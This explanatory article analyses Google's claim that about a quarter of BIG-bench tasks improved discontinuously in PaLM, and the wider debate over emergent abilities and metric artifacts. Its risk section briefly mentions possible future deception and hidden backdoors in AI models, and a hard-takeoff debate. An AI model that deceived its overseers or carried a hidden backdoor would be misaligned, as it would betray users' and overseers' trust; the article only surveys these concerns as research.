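# Google's claim that a quarter of BIG-bench tasks improved discontinuously in PaLM

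## What Google claimed about PaLM, and how a jump is measured

PaLM (Pathways Language Model) is a large language model that Google announced on 4 April 2022. At the time, Google's researchers reported that on about a quarter of the tasks in a test suite named BIG-bench, scores rose far more steeply between the middle-sized and largest versions of PaLM than the scores of the two smaller versions had suggested. They called these rises "discontinuous improvements". The claim soon became part of a wider debate over emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller ones lack.

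A language model is an artificial neural network that learns to predict text. During training, it takes in a passage one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability in similar contexts (Bowman, 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*). The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

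Google trained PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (8B, 62B and 540B). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the training details, and *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) gives the same sizes and amount of text.

| Model | Training text | Training computation (arithmetic operations) | Increase in parameters over the size below |
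|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 780 billion tokens | 3.74 × 10²² | – |
| PaLM 62B | 780 billion tokens | 2.90 × 10²³ | 7.75-fold |
| PaLM 540B | 780 billion tokens | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | 8.71-fold |

Google trained all three models on the same amount of text. The computation figures work out to six operations per parameter per token, so computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For PaLM, it therefore makes almost no difference whether "scale" means parameters or computation.

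BIG-bench is short for the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark. Researchers contributed tasks meant to test abilities that they believed were beyond the language models of the time. The subjects include linguistics, childhood development, mathematics, biology, physics, social bias and software development. One abstract of *Beyond the Imitation Game* reports 207 tasks and over 400 authors at 132 institutions, while a later version reports 204 tasks and 450 authors. More than 150 tasks were available when Google announced PaLM.

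Google's testers mostly used few-shot prompting, in which the model receives a handful of worked examples, each a question with its answer, followed by a new question to answer. The model is not retrained for the task. A "5-shot" result comes from a prompt with five examples.

### The paper and the blog post

The claim comes from *PaLM*, the technical paper by Chowdhery and colleagues. According to its abstract, "a significant number" of BIG-bench tasks showed discontinuous improvements, meaning that performance rose steeply as the researchers scaled up to their largest model. Chowdhery and colleagues put the share at about 25%, which is 37 or 38 tasks if it refers to some 150.

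Google's blog post on the day of the announcement does not mention discontinuities, although it refers repeatedly to "breakthrough" performance and one caption describes scale as "unlocking new capabilities". In the post, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) compared PaLM with Gopher and Chinchilla, two models from Google's sister company DeepMind, on the 58 BIG-bench tasks for which all three had results. PaLM's average performance on those tasks followed "a log-linear behavior similar to prior models". This means that each multiplication of the model's size by a given factor adds about the same number of points, so the scores form a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Narang and Chowdhery took the line as a sign that the gains from scale had not yet levelled off. They also reported that PaLM 540B, with five examples, did better than the average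 person on the same tasks.

Early readers picked up both messages, sometimes side by side. By 6 April, the model's page on the online forum LessWrong, LessWrong's *PaLM* (2022), said that Google claimed "discontinuous jumps in capabilities" as the model scales. Clark, in *Import AI 291*, an issue of an AI research newsletter from the same month, used the heading "Discontinuous capability jumps" and a few paragraphs later quoted the log-linear sentence from the blog post. The examples under that heading were dramatic improvements in reasoning, natural language inference and reading comprehension. But a large improvement is not necessarily discontinuous, because a model can beat every earlier record while staying on trend. A discontinuous improvement can also leave a model poor at the task.

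Other Google researchers soon used this pattern to choose 21 BIG-bench tasks for *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), a paper on improving PaLM with a small amount of further training. Their main criterion was that PaLM's performance stayed roughly flat between 8B and 62B parameters, then rose suddenly at 540B. PaLM 540B scored 97.7 on one of the tasks, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 54.2 on another, about context. But the suite also included tasks on which even the 540B model was close to random guessing, so not all 21 showed a jump.

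### How a smooth average can hide uneven tasks

A straight line for the average and a steep rise on a quarter of the tasks are compatible. Consider four invented tasks, with scores in per cent:

| | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 27 | 30 | 60 |
| Task B | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Task C | 40 | 52 | 58 |
| Task D | 35 | 48 | 52 |
| Average | 33 | 45 | 57.5 |

The average score rises 12 points from 8B to 62B and 12.5 points from 62B to 540B. The second step is slightly longer on a logarithmic scale, so the average follows an almost perfectly straight line. But Task A, one of the four tasks, barely improves in the first step and then doubles its score in the second. The other three improve mostly in the first step and then begin to level off, which offsets Task A's late gain.

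Bowman reproduces a chart of 202 BIG-bench tasks. Overall, scores tend to improve with scale, but scores on individual tasks may rise gradually, rise abruptly, stay level, fall or fluctuate. Two months before PaLM, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) had drawn the same contrast between smooth performance across many tasks and abrupt changes in specific abilities. In one of its examples, adding three-digit numbers, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

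Google's two statements may also cover different tasks. The average includes only the 58 tasks that Gopher and Chinchilla were also tested on, and the full suite has almost three times as many. For both reasons, the straight line in the blog post is poor evidence against the 25% claim.

### Turning a steep rise into a number

The abstract's phrase "steeply increased" does not specify how steep a rise has to be, so counting jumps requires a rule. The rule below is a simple illustration, not a description of Chowdhery and colleagues' procedure.

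Take a model's accuracy, the percentage of questions that it answers correctly, and write a₈, a₆₂ and a₅₄₀ for the three sizes. Draw a straight line through the two smaller models, with size on a logarithmic axis, and extend it to 540 billion parameters. The distance from 8B to 62B is the logarithm of 62/8, or 0.889 in base 10. The distance from 62B to 540B is the logarithm of 540/62, or 0.940. The second step is therefore 1.057 times as long as the first, and on a straight line it should bring 1.057 times the gain. The jump J is whatever the largest model scores beyond that projection:

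**J = a₅₄₀ − [a₆₂ + 1.057 × (a₆₂ − a₈)]**

On Task A, the three models score 27%, 30% and 60%, so the first step adds 3 points. The projection for 540B is 30 + 1.057 × 3, or 33.2%. The actual score is 60%, so the jump is 26.8 points. Using training computation instead of parameters changes the factor only from 1.057 to 1.058.

Tasks B, C and D have jumps of −11.1, −6.7 and −9.7 points. The four jumps average −0.2, which is also the jump of the average scores, because the jump of an average is always the average of the jumps. So if an average over many tasks lies on a straight line while a quarter of the tasks jump by 10 points or more, the remaining tasks must fall short of their own projections by at least 3.3 points on average.

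The formula can inflate a count of discontinuous improvements because it compares the last gain with the one before it, regardless of whether the largest model has become good at the task. Suppose the 8B, 62B and 540B models score 33%, 28% and 35%. The line through the first two points slopes down to 22.7% at 540B, so the jump is 12.3 points, although the 540B model scores only 2 points higher than the 8B model. A careful count would also require, for instance, that the largest model do clearly better than guessing.

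BIG-bench introduced another measure, called breakthroughness. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reproduces the definition. Breakthroughness is a ratio. The numerator is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. The denominator is the square root of the median squared change in score from each model to the next larger one. A companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared changes instead of the median.

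Breakthroughness and linearity can differ when there are enough models. For example, if six model sizes score 24, 25, 26, 25, 27 and 60, four of the five steps are tiny, so the median step is tiny too, and breakthroughness is 36 while linearity is 2.4. A steady climb from 24 to 60 gives 5 for both. PaLM's three sizes give only two steps, and the median of two numbers is the same as their mean. The two measures are therefore equal for any set of scores, so comparing them can't distinguish a sudden rise from a steady one.

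### A bend in a curve and a break in a curve

In mathematics, a function is discontinuous at a point if it has a break there, meaning a gap in its values that doesn't shrink to zero however close one gets to the point. Scores from three models cannot establish such a break, because a smooth curve can pass through any three scores, and PaLM has no version between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

An ordinary S-shaped curve can produce such a jump. On a multiple-choice task with four options, for example, accuracy might climb from the 25% that guessing yields towards 100% along a moderately steep logistic curve, with the halfway point at 540 billion parameters. The three PaLM sizes would then score 25.3%, 29.2% and 62.5%, which is a jump of about 29 points by Google's measure. If Google had also trained models with 100, 200 and 300 billion parameters, they would have scored about 32%, 41% and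 49%, and the results would look like a steady climb.

The straight line is a questionable baseline because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and, on a multiple-choice task, seldom falls far below chance. If accuracy rises from chance to near 100% as models grow, its curve has to bend upwards at some point and flatten later. J is large and positive if the upward bend falls between 62B and 540B, and negative if the flattening falls there. The number of jumps therefore depends partly on which three model sizes Google chose.

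Other model families offer a finer view. Wei and colleagues list eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, an earlier Google model, the smallest with 2.1 million parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that smooth change can look discontinuous when only five data points span many orders of magnitude. PaLM has three points, which span a little under two orders of magnitude. The paper credits the warning to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), which says researchers still dispute whether such discontinuities are real, partly because closely spaced data is scarce and partly because of the choice of scoring rule.

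Stella Biderman, a researcher at the open-source AI collective EleutherAI, raised a related objection in April 2022 in a thread titled *Thoughts on Google's PaLM, a 540B parameter language model*. Biderman asked whether anyone had studied the value of drawing straight lines through three data points on log-log plots, and called using such plots to interpolate "extremely suspicious". The remark was about a common habit in the field rather than the 25% count, but it also applies to the count, because a log-linear projection from PaLM rests on only two points. A line always fits two points exactly, so they cannot show whether the trend is linear. Biderman had also written a BIG-bench task on identifying mathematical theorems and wanted to see where it fell on Google's plot, but could not find the raw data.

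### How much of a jump can be luck

A score on a finite set of questions is an estimate. A model that would answer 30% of all possible questions of some type correctly might get 26 right in one set of 100 and 35 in another. The jump formula magnifies these chance errors, especially at the middle size, because the 62B score is the starting point of the projection and is also used to calculate its slope. If the 62B model scores 5 points too low by chance, J rises by 10.3 points.

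The figures below show the size of the effect on an invented task and are not measurements of PaLM. The calculation is for a case in which all three models have a true accuracy of exactly 30%, so scale makes no difference, and their errors are independent. The standard deviation of one score is then √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of questions. The standard deviation of J is 2.52 times as large, because the squared weights of the three scores in the formula add up to 1² + 2.057² + 1.057², whose square root is 2.52. The last column uses the normal approximation and an example threshold of 10 points.

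| Questions in the task | Standard deviation of one score | Standard deviation of J | Chance that J exceeds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.1 points | 20.4 points | 31% |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 11.5 points | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.3% |

With 100 questions, a task with no real change in performance would appear to jump nearly one time in five. In a suite of 150 such tasks, about 29 would appear to jump. With 1,000 questions each, the expected number falls below one. Raising the threshold also reduces false jumps. At 100 questions, chance produces a jump of more than 20 points only 4% of the time, and one as large as Task A's 26.8 points about 1% of the time.

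The table includes a row for 32 questions because some BIG-bench tasks are that small. Wei and colleagues note that a task on logical arguments has only 32 samples, which may add noise to its curve. When they sorted the BIG-bench tasks by how scores change with scale, they set three aside for having too few examples.

The assumption of independent errors makes the table overstate the chance of a false jump. All three PaLM models answer the same questions, so a hard set tends to lower all three scores, and a shift common to all three cancels out of J. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation at 100 questions drops from 11.5 to 8.2 points and the chance of a false jump from 19% to about 11%. The calculation also leaves out the variation that would appear if Google trained the same model again from a different random start, and this omission makes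 the table understate the chance of a false jump.

Anyone with the scores for each task could roughly check how many of the large jumps are due to sampling noise. Noise is symmetrical, so on its own it produces as many scores more than 10 points below the projection as more than 10 points above it. Tasks that level off add to the low scores. The number of scores more than 10 points below the projection is therefore an approximate upper limit on the number of large positive jumps caused by noise.

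## From discontinuous improvement to emergent abilities

In June 2022, two months after Google announced PaLM, Wei and colleagues gathered similar results from PaLM and several other model families under the name "emergent abilities". They define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and describe emergence as a change in quantity that results in a change in kind.

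This definition differs from the PaLM paper's "discontinuous improvement". The jump formula compares the largest model's score with a line through the two smaller models' scores, whereas Wei and colleagues compare each score with chance. The three invented tasks below each have four answer options, so guessing yields 25%.

| Invented task | 8B | 62B | 540B | Jump | First model clearly above chance |
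|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task E | 40 | 45 | 75 | 24.7 points | 8B |
| Task F | 25 | 45 | 60 | −6.1 points | 62B |
| Task G | 25 | 26 | 60 | 32.9 points | 540B |

Task E has a large jump, but even the smallest model scores well above chance, so the scores don't show an emergent ability. Task F does show an emergent ability, because the 8B model scores near chance and the 62B model scores above it. But its improvement isn't discontinuous, because the 540B model scores below its projection. Task G shows both. When the two smaller models score near chance, the projection is near chance too, so the jump is about as large as the 540B model's lead over chance. The two ideas therefore overlap most on tasks that only the largest PaLM model could do.

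### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Two of the paper's co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by how scores changed with scale. They did this by hand because, in their view, any formula for "near-random" would carry the same subjective judgement. They worked together and were confident about every task that they labelled emergent. But because they did not rate the tasks separately, nobody can tell from their work how often two readers of the same curves would disagree. Their published lists give these totals:

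| How scores change with scale | Tasks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Near chance until GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Near chance for every model | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

The last group includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but size made no consistent difference. One of them is the task on mathematical theorems that Biderman had wanted to find on Google's plot.

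Wei's companion list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, gives the first model to show each ability. Of the 42 PaLM tasks, 3 emerged at 8B, 14 at 62B and 25 at 540B, the last being about 12% of the 210 tasks. The three tasks at 8B count as emergent only by comparison with other model families, because 8B is the smallest PaLM model.

The total of 137 is harder to interpret. It consists of 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, 7 other tasks, and 12 techniques (mostly ways of prompting) that help only sufficiently large models. A model that gets better at exams in general may rise above chance in many subjects at once, so the 51 subjects are unlikely to be 51 independent cases.

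Wei and colleagues also looked for a pattern in the kinds of task that show emergence, but found no clear trend. Rates of emergence were highest in analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low rates, which surprised them because some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic.

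### Why these counts neither confirm nor refute the 25%

Neither the 12% nor the 20% for all PaLM sizes can be used to check Google's 25%. The 20% includes 17 tasks that PaLM could already do at 8B or 62B, and its scores on those may not have jumped at 540B. Both shares omit the 25 tasks that GPT-3 or LaMDA managed first, because each task appears in only one list, but PaLM's scores on some of them could still have risen steeply between 62B and 540B. Both also leave out jumps that begin above chance, as in Task E.

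The task sets differ too, because BIG-bench had grown to 210 tasks by the time Wei and colleagues sorted them. They made their own count and did not repeat the 25% figure, although Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers.

According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), the organisers of BIG-bench found "breakthroughs", or rapid and dramatic jumps at some threshold, on a much smaller share of the tasks, about 5%. The 67 emergent tasks on Wei's list make up 32% of the 210. Published shares for these similar-sounding phenomena thus range from 5% to 32%, depending on the definition, the models and the version of BIG-bench.

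Of the 21 tasks that *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* uses, 19 are among the 25 that Wei places at 540B. This overlap is weak confirmation of Wei's list, because Wei and Yi Tay worked on both papers and the later one took its selection criterion from the earlier one. On one of the 19 shared tasks, a set of physics questions, PaLM 540B scored only 7.6, so an ability can count as emergent while the model still gets most of the answers wrong.

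### Word in Context

One of the best-known examples, the Word in Context test, comes from outside BIG-bench. A model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets half the answers right. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. PaLM 540B did clearly better. It was trained with about eight times as much computation as the largest GPT-3 and four and a half times as much as the largest Chinchilla.

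The result undercut an earlier explanation from OpenAI's researchers, who had suggested that GPT-3 might be failing because of its architecture or because it learned only to predict the next token. They had proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions, but PaLM succeeded with the same general design as GPT-3 when scaled from 62B to 540B parameters. Wei and colleagues therefore consider tasks that no current model can do, such as the 45 in their table, prime candidates for future emergence.

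The threshold is hard to locate, however, because none of the models compared was trained with between 5.6 × 10²³ operations (Chinchilla) and 2.5 × 10²⁴ (PaLM). Wei and Tay (2022) put it above 10²⁴ in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog, but scores could have begun to rise anywhere between Chinchilla and PaLM, and could have risen gradually.

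It can also be hard to tell whether a model performs better than chance. GPT-3 scored about 55% on one set of Word in Context questions when given several worked examples instead of one, but this advantage over guessing did not seem to come from scale and did not hold on the official test set.

### Causes other than size

PaLM 62B did better than chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored close to chance. Those models have 175 and 137 billion parameters, more than twice as many as PaLM 62B. PaLM 62B also used slightly less training computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA.

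Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more languages and more code, and from design differences such as splitting numbers into single digits. PaLM 62B was also trained on 780 billion tokens of text, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3 and 674 billion for LaMDA. Nobody had run the very expensive experiments needed to separate these causes.

The 14 tasks are the same 14 that Wei lists at 62B. With the three at 8B, 17 of the 42 abilities credited to PaLM emerged in a version with fewer parameters than models that had failed the same tasks, so size alone cannot explain those 17.

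More direct evidence comes from U-PaLM, which Google's researchers made by training PaLM further. PaLM had processed text only from left to right. In half of the additional training, the model continued passages whose openings it could process in both directions. In the other half, it filled in missing stretches of text. For the 540B version, this took 1.3 billion tokens from the original training text and added 0.16% to the computation.

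U-PaLM 540B beat PaLM 540B on 19 of the 21 selected BIG-bench tasks, averaging 67.7 to PaLM's 64.3. The largest gain in points was on a sarcasm detection test, where the score rose from 69.1 to 86.1. On at least three tasks, performance began to climb at 62B instead of 540B.

On two other tasks, the 8B version of U-PaLM outscored PaLM 540B, which has more than 67 times as many parameters. The tasks were working out whether a series of turns and steps leads back to the starting point, and naming a shape from the code that draws it. The researchers think that reading the whole question in both directions helps with such problems.

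Google's researchers had picked most of these tasks because PaLM scored poorly on them at 8B and 62B. Some of those low scores may have been bad luck, which would exaggerate the improvement at 62B. Luck is a less plausible reason for an 8B model to overtake a 540B one, so a different training method can change the model size at which scores rise. The 25% figure describes PaLM as Google first trained it and does not establish how large a model must be to do a given task.

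### How the idea spread

The early accounts, LessWrong's *PaLM* page and Clark's, repeated the claim about PaLM itself without giving a percentage. Clark concluded that simply scaling up language models can lead to "quite profound jumps in capability".

Later coverage was mostly about emergence in general. TechTalks' *AI scientists are studying the “emergent” abilities of large language models* (2022) covers the work of Wei and colleagues and mentions PaLM mainly for the Word in Context result. The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* reports Wei's total of 137 emergent abilities. The 2023 article in Quanta Magazine mentions PaLM only for its size, and the magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, on the later dispute over metrics, does not mention it. None of these articles gives the 25% figure.

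The Decoder presented emergent abilities as a good case for further scaling, and Wei had drawn the same conclusion from the list. In August 2022, TechTalks quoted a version of the paper in which further scaling "will likely endow" larger models with new emergent abilities. The later, peer-reviewed version only raises the question of whether it could. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since past surprises don't guarantee more of them. Wei and colleagues note that some abilities may never emerge and that others may emerge but stop improving while performance is still poor.

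### Arguments about risk

If useful abilities can appear without warning, harmful ones might too. In a section on such "emergent risks", Wei and colleagues cite findings that larger models can show more social bias when a question is ambiguous, and are more likely to memorise their training data. They also list dangers future models might pose, including inadvertent deception and hidden "backdoor" vulnerabilities. But they consider these risks important whether or not they meet the definition of emergence, and a risk that grows smoothly with scale can be just as serious.

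On LessWrong, aog, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models [Linkpost]*, connected the paper to the debate over a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap to general machine intelligence. aog, who had previously argued against that scenario, called the paper "strong evidence" that language models often have surprising jumps, but said it did not entirely resolve the debate.

The idea then entered proposals for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem," in which overall performance tends to improve smoothly but specific abilities can improve quite suddenly, and argues that regulators should therefore require thorough testing before release. The paper acknowledges that researchers dispute sudden emergence, but its case for testing does not depend on who is right, because it also points out that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible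 task and that users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after release. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for advanced AI, is less guarded and describes emergent capabilities as unpredictable jumps that pose a significant safety risk.

Google DeepMind took nearly the opposite position in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its safety plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. The plan can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A quarter of tasks jumping in one step would be a concern about frequency, but it would not show that general ability had jumped, and PaLM's average score stayed on trend.

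DeepMind's researchers report that most known cases of emergence involve gains of no more than 50 percentage points. They found only a few in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task designed to trip up language models. Both jumps followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more.

Three BIG-bench tasks may belong with those cases. Wei lists them as emerging at PaLM 540B, which scored 97.7, 92.3 and 91.2 on them. They qualify only if PaLM 62B performed close to chance, which is uncertain because the label was assigned by eye.

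*Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter in deeplearning.ai's newsletter, argues that most capabilities develop slowly, that apparent suddenness may be an artifact of the metric, and that people would therefore see deliberate deception by AI coming "from far away". Even if the argument about metrics is right, a gradual change gives warning only if someone is tracking a measure that reveals it.

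## Whether the choice of metric creates the jumps

A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford, argued that sudden rises can come from the metric even when the models themselves improve smoothly. The organisers of BIG-bench had already noticed that accuracy on a task could rise sharply without a sharp fall in cross-entropy loss, which decreases continuously as a model gives more probability to the correct text. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into predictions and tested them.

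### From correct tokens to correct answers

Schaeffer and colleagues start by assuming that a model's error on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. For illustration, they let the loss per token follow a power law, (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N increases.

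The next premise concerns exact string match, a metric that gives 1 if the whole answer matches the target and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L. The table below illustrates this with invented percentages for the three PaLM sizes. The last column is calculated with the jump formula.

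| | 8B | 62B | 540B | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 50 | 70 | 90 | −1.1 points |
| Two tokens | 25 | 49 | 81 | 6.6 points |
| Five tokens | 3 | 17 | 59 | 27.8 points |
| Ten tokens | 0.1 | 3 | 35 | 29.2 points |
| Twenty tokens | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 12 | 12.0 points |

The same steady gain in per-token accuracy produces no jump on one-token answers and a jump of about 28 points on five-token answers. The jump disappears under a metric that gives partial credit, such as token edit distance, which counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer. If p is the chance of getting each token right, the edit distance for five-token answers is roughly 5 × (1 − p), or 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 for the three models, so it falls by one edit at each step.

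Smoothness alone does not determine the size of the jump. If the loss per token followed a power law through the first two models, p would reach 84% at 540B instead of 90%. Accuracy on five-token answers would then be 41%, and the jump would shrink to 10 points.

The argument also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true in practice. If a model tends to get either all the tokens in an answer right or all of them wrong, whole-answer accuracy is close to the per-token accuracy p, and the jump largely disappears.

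Small test sets make the rise look more abrupt. In the ten-token example, the 8B model would get about one answer in 1,024 right, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. It would then appear to lack an ability that it has in a weak form.

None of this makes the 28 points an error. The 540B model in the example does complete 59% of the answers and the 62B model only 17%, a difference that matters to anyone who needs a complete answer. This is therefore an argument against inferring that something abrupt happened inside the models, not against Google's count of steep rises.

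### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Multiple choice grade is 1 if a model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 40% to 49% leaves the score at 0, but raising it to 51% changes the score to 1. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a score with a threshold can jump even if the underlying quantity rises in arbitrarily small steps.

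That explains a jump on one question, but a task's score is an average over many questions. If the three PaLM sizes assigned the correct option probabilities of 40%, 48% and 56% on every two-option question in a task, their scores would be 0, 0 and 100. If the probabilities varied across questions with the same averages and a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores would be about 16, 42 and 73, and the jump would be only 3 points. Multiple choice grade makes a task jump only if many questions cross the threshold at nearly the same model size. The explanation is therefore less complete for multiple-choice tasks than for exact string match.

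### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with scale, but performance improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts.

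This is the most direct test in the paper, because only the scoring changed. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, updated 2026), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci object that token edit distance measures arithmetic poorly. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is one edit away but 7,000 too low. The objection is fair for a metric meant to grade arithmetic, but less so for one meant to detect partial progress.

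Berti and colleagues also point out that the graph of the larger test has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes steep rises look gentler. Accuracy on the longer answers still rises from under 10% to nearly 100%. The small models did have some ability, but it is also true that whole-answer accuracy rose steeply. The evidence for smoothness is also weak for the largest models, since the test included none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. That 26-fold gap is wider than the one between PaLM 62B and 540B.

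### Counting metrics in BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if the abilities themselves were emergent, the emergence should appear under every reasonable metric. They searched published BIG-bench results with an "emergence score", which uses the same formula as breakthroughness, and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39, and two of those, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

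The 92% means little without the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics, which the paper does not give. If 92% of all tasks used them, emergence would be no more common under them than under other metrics. If 80% did, tasks with these metrics would be about three times as likely to show emergence as the others, and if half did, more than eleven times as likely. Only a large difference would suggest that the metrics create the jumps.

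The count of 5 out of 39 has a similar weakness. Judging by names such as "gender_minority_bias_score" and "targets_reached", some metrics are probably used for only one or a few tasks. About a third of BIG-bench tasks are on Wei's list, so a metric used for a single task would have roughly a two-in-three chance of showing no emergence even if the choice of metric made no difference. Comparing several metrics on the same task would be more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-bench often makes this possible, but they do not report how many emergent tasks had a continuous alternative.

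Berti and colleagues also question the cut-off. By their account, a case counted as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of just 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The cut-off is even less suitable for PaLM, because with three model sizes the score can never exceed 2, so no set of PaLM results could have passed. A perfectly steady climb gets the maximum of 2, which is higher than the 1.4 for a flat line followed by a leap.

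Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that BIG-bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some apparent emergence could arise by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million. Those figures multiply to only 88,000, but that is still large enough for this to happen. Chance is a less likely explanation for discontinuous improvement by one model family on a quarter of all tasks, unless many of those tasks are very small.

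### Rescoring LaMDA

Schaeffer and colleagues used LaMDA outputs published by BIG-bench to rescore four of its multiple-choice tasks. When they replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score, a continuous metric based on the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, the sudden improvements disappeared. Berti and colleagues say that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, had not looked emergent under the original metric either.

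Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the more serious problem that a Brier score can improve before a model has learned anything about the questions. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each has 0.75. Lower is better, so going from the first to the second looks like a large improvement, but the model has only stopped being overconfident. Only a score below 0.75 would be evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

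Du and colleagues applied this standard to the LaMDA graphs. They assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, because the published values would otherwise be too low. On that assumption, guessing gives a score of 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then be consistent with an ability that first appears in the largest model.

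### Creating emergence in vision models

In the remaining experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce emergence on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Requiring a model to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row had the same effect.

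These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of emergence in models where nobody had reported it. They do not show how often this happened in BIG-bench.

### Evidence from continuous measures

Wei and colleagues examined the role of metrics before Schaeffer and colleagues did, and called metrics without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for emergence, partly because it also appeared in classification tasks, where a model only picks an option. The point about thresholds in multiple choice weakens that argument, but Wei and colleagues' data remain useful.

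"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted cross-entropy loss for six BIG-bench tasks that it classed as emergent in LaMDA. On all six, loss improved among models with up to 27 billion parameters, even though their ordinary scores were still close to chance. This supports the idea that coarse metrics hide progress. But on the three tasks that required written answers, loss also began to improve faster at the scale where the ordinary score rose sharply. The premise that per-token performance improves smoothly may therefore not hold exactly for individual tasks. The smooth curves of scaling laws can hide such changes because they average over large amounts of text.

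On the three classification tasks, the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options both rose at first as models got larger. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models making fewer extreme predictions. The log-probabilities diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially. Until then, loss on the correct option had improved without the models getting better at distinguishing it from the incorrect ones.

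Wei and colleagues also rescored three tasks with written answers using every metric that BIG-bench provides for them, including several that give partial credit, and performance looked emergent under all of them. But some partial-credit metrics can also change abruptly when a model improves gradually, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, which compares short word sequences in an answer with those in a reference text, multiplies its components together, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a similar metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

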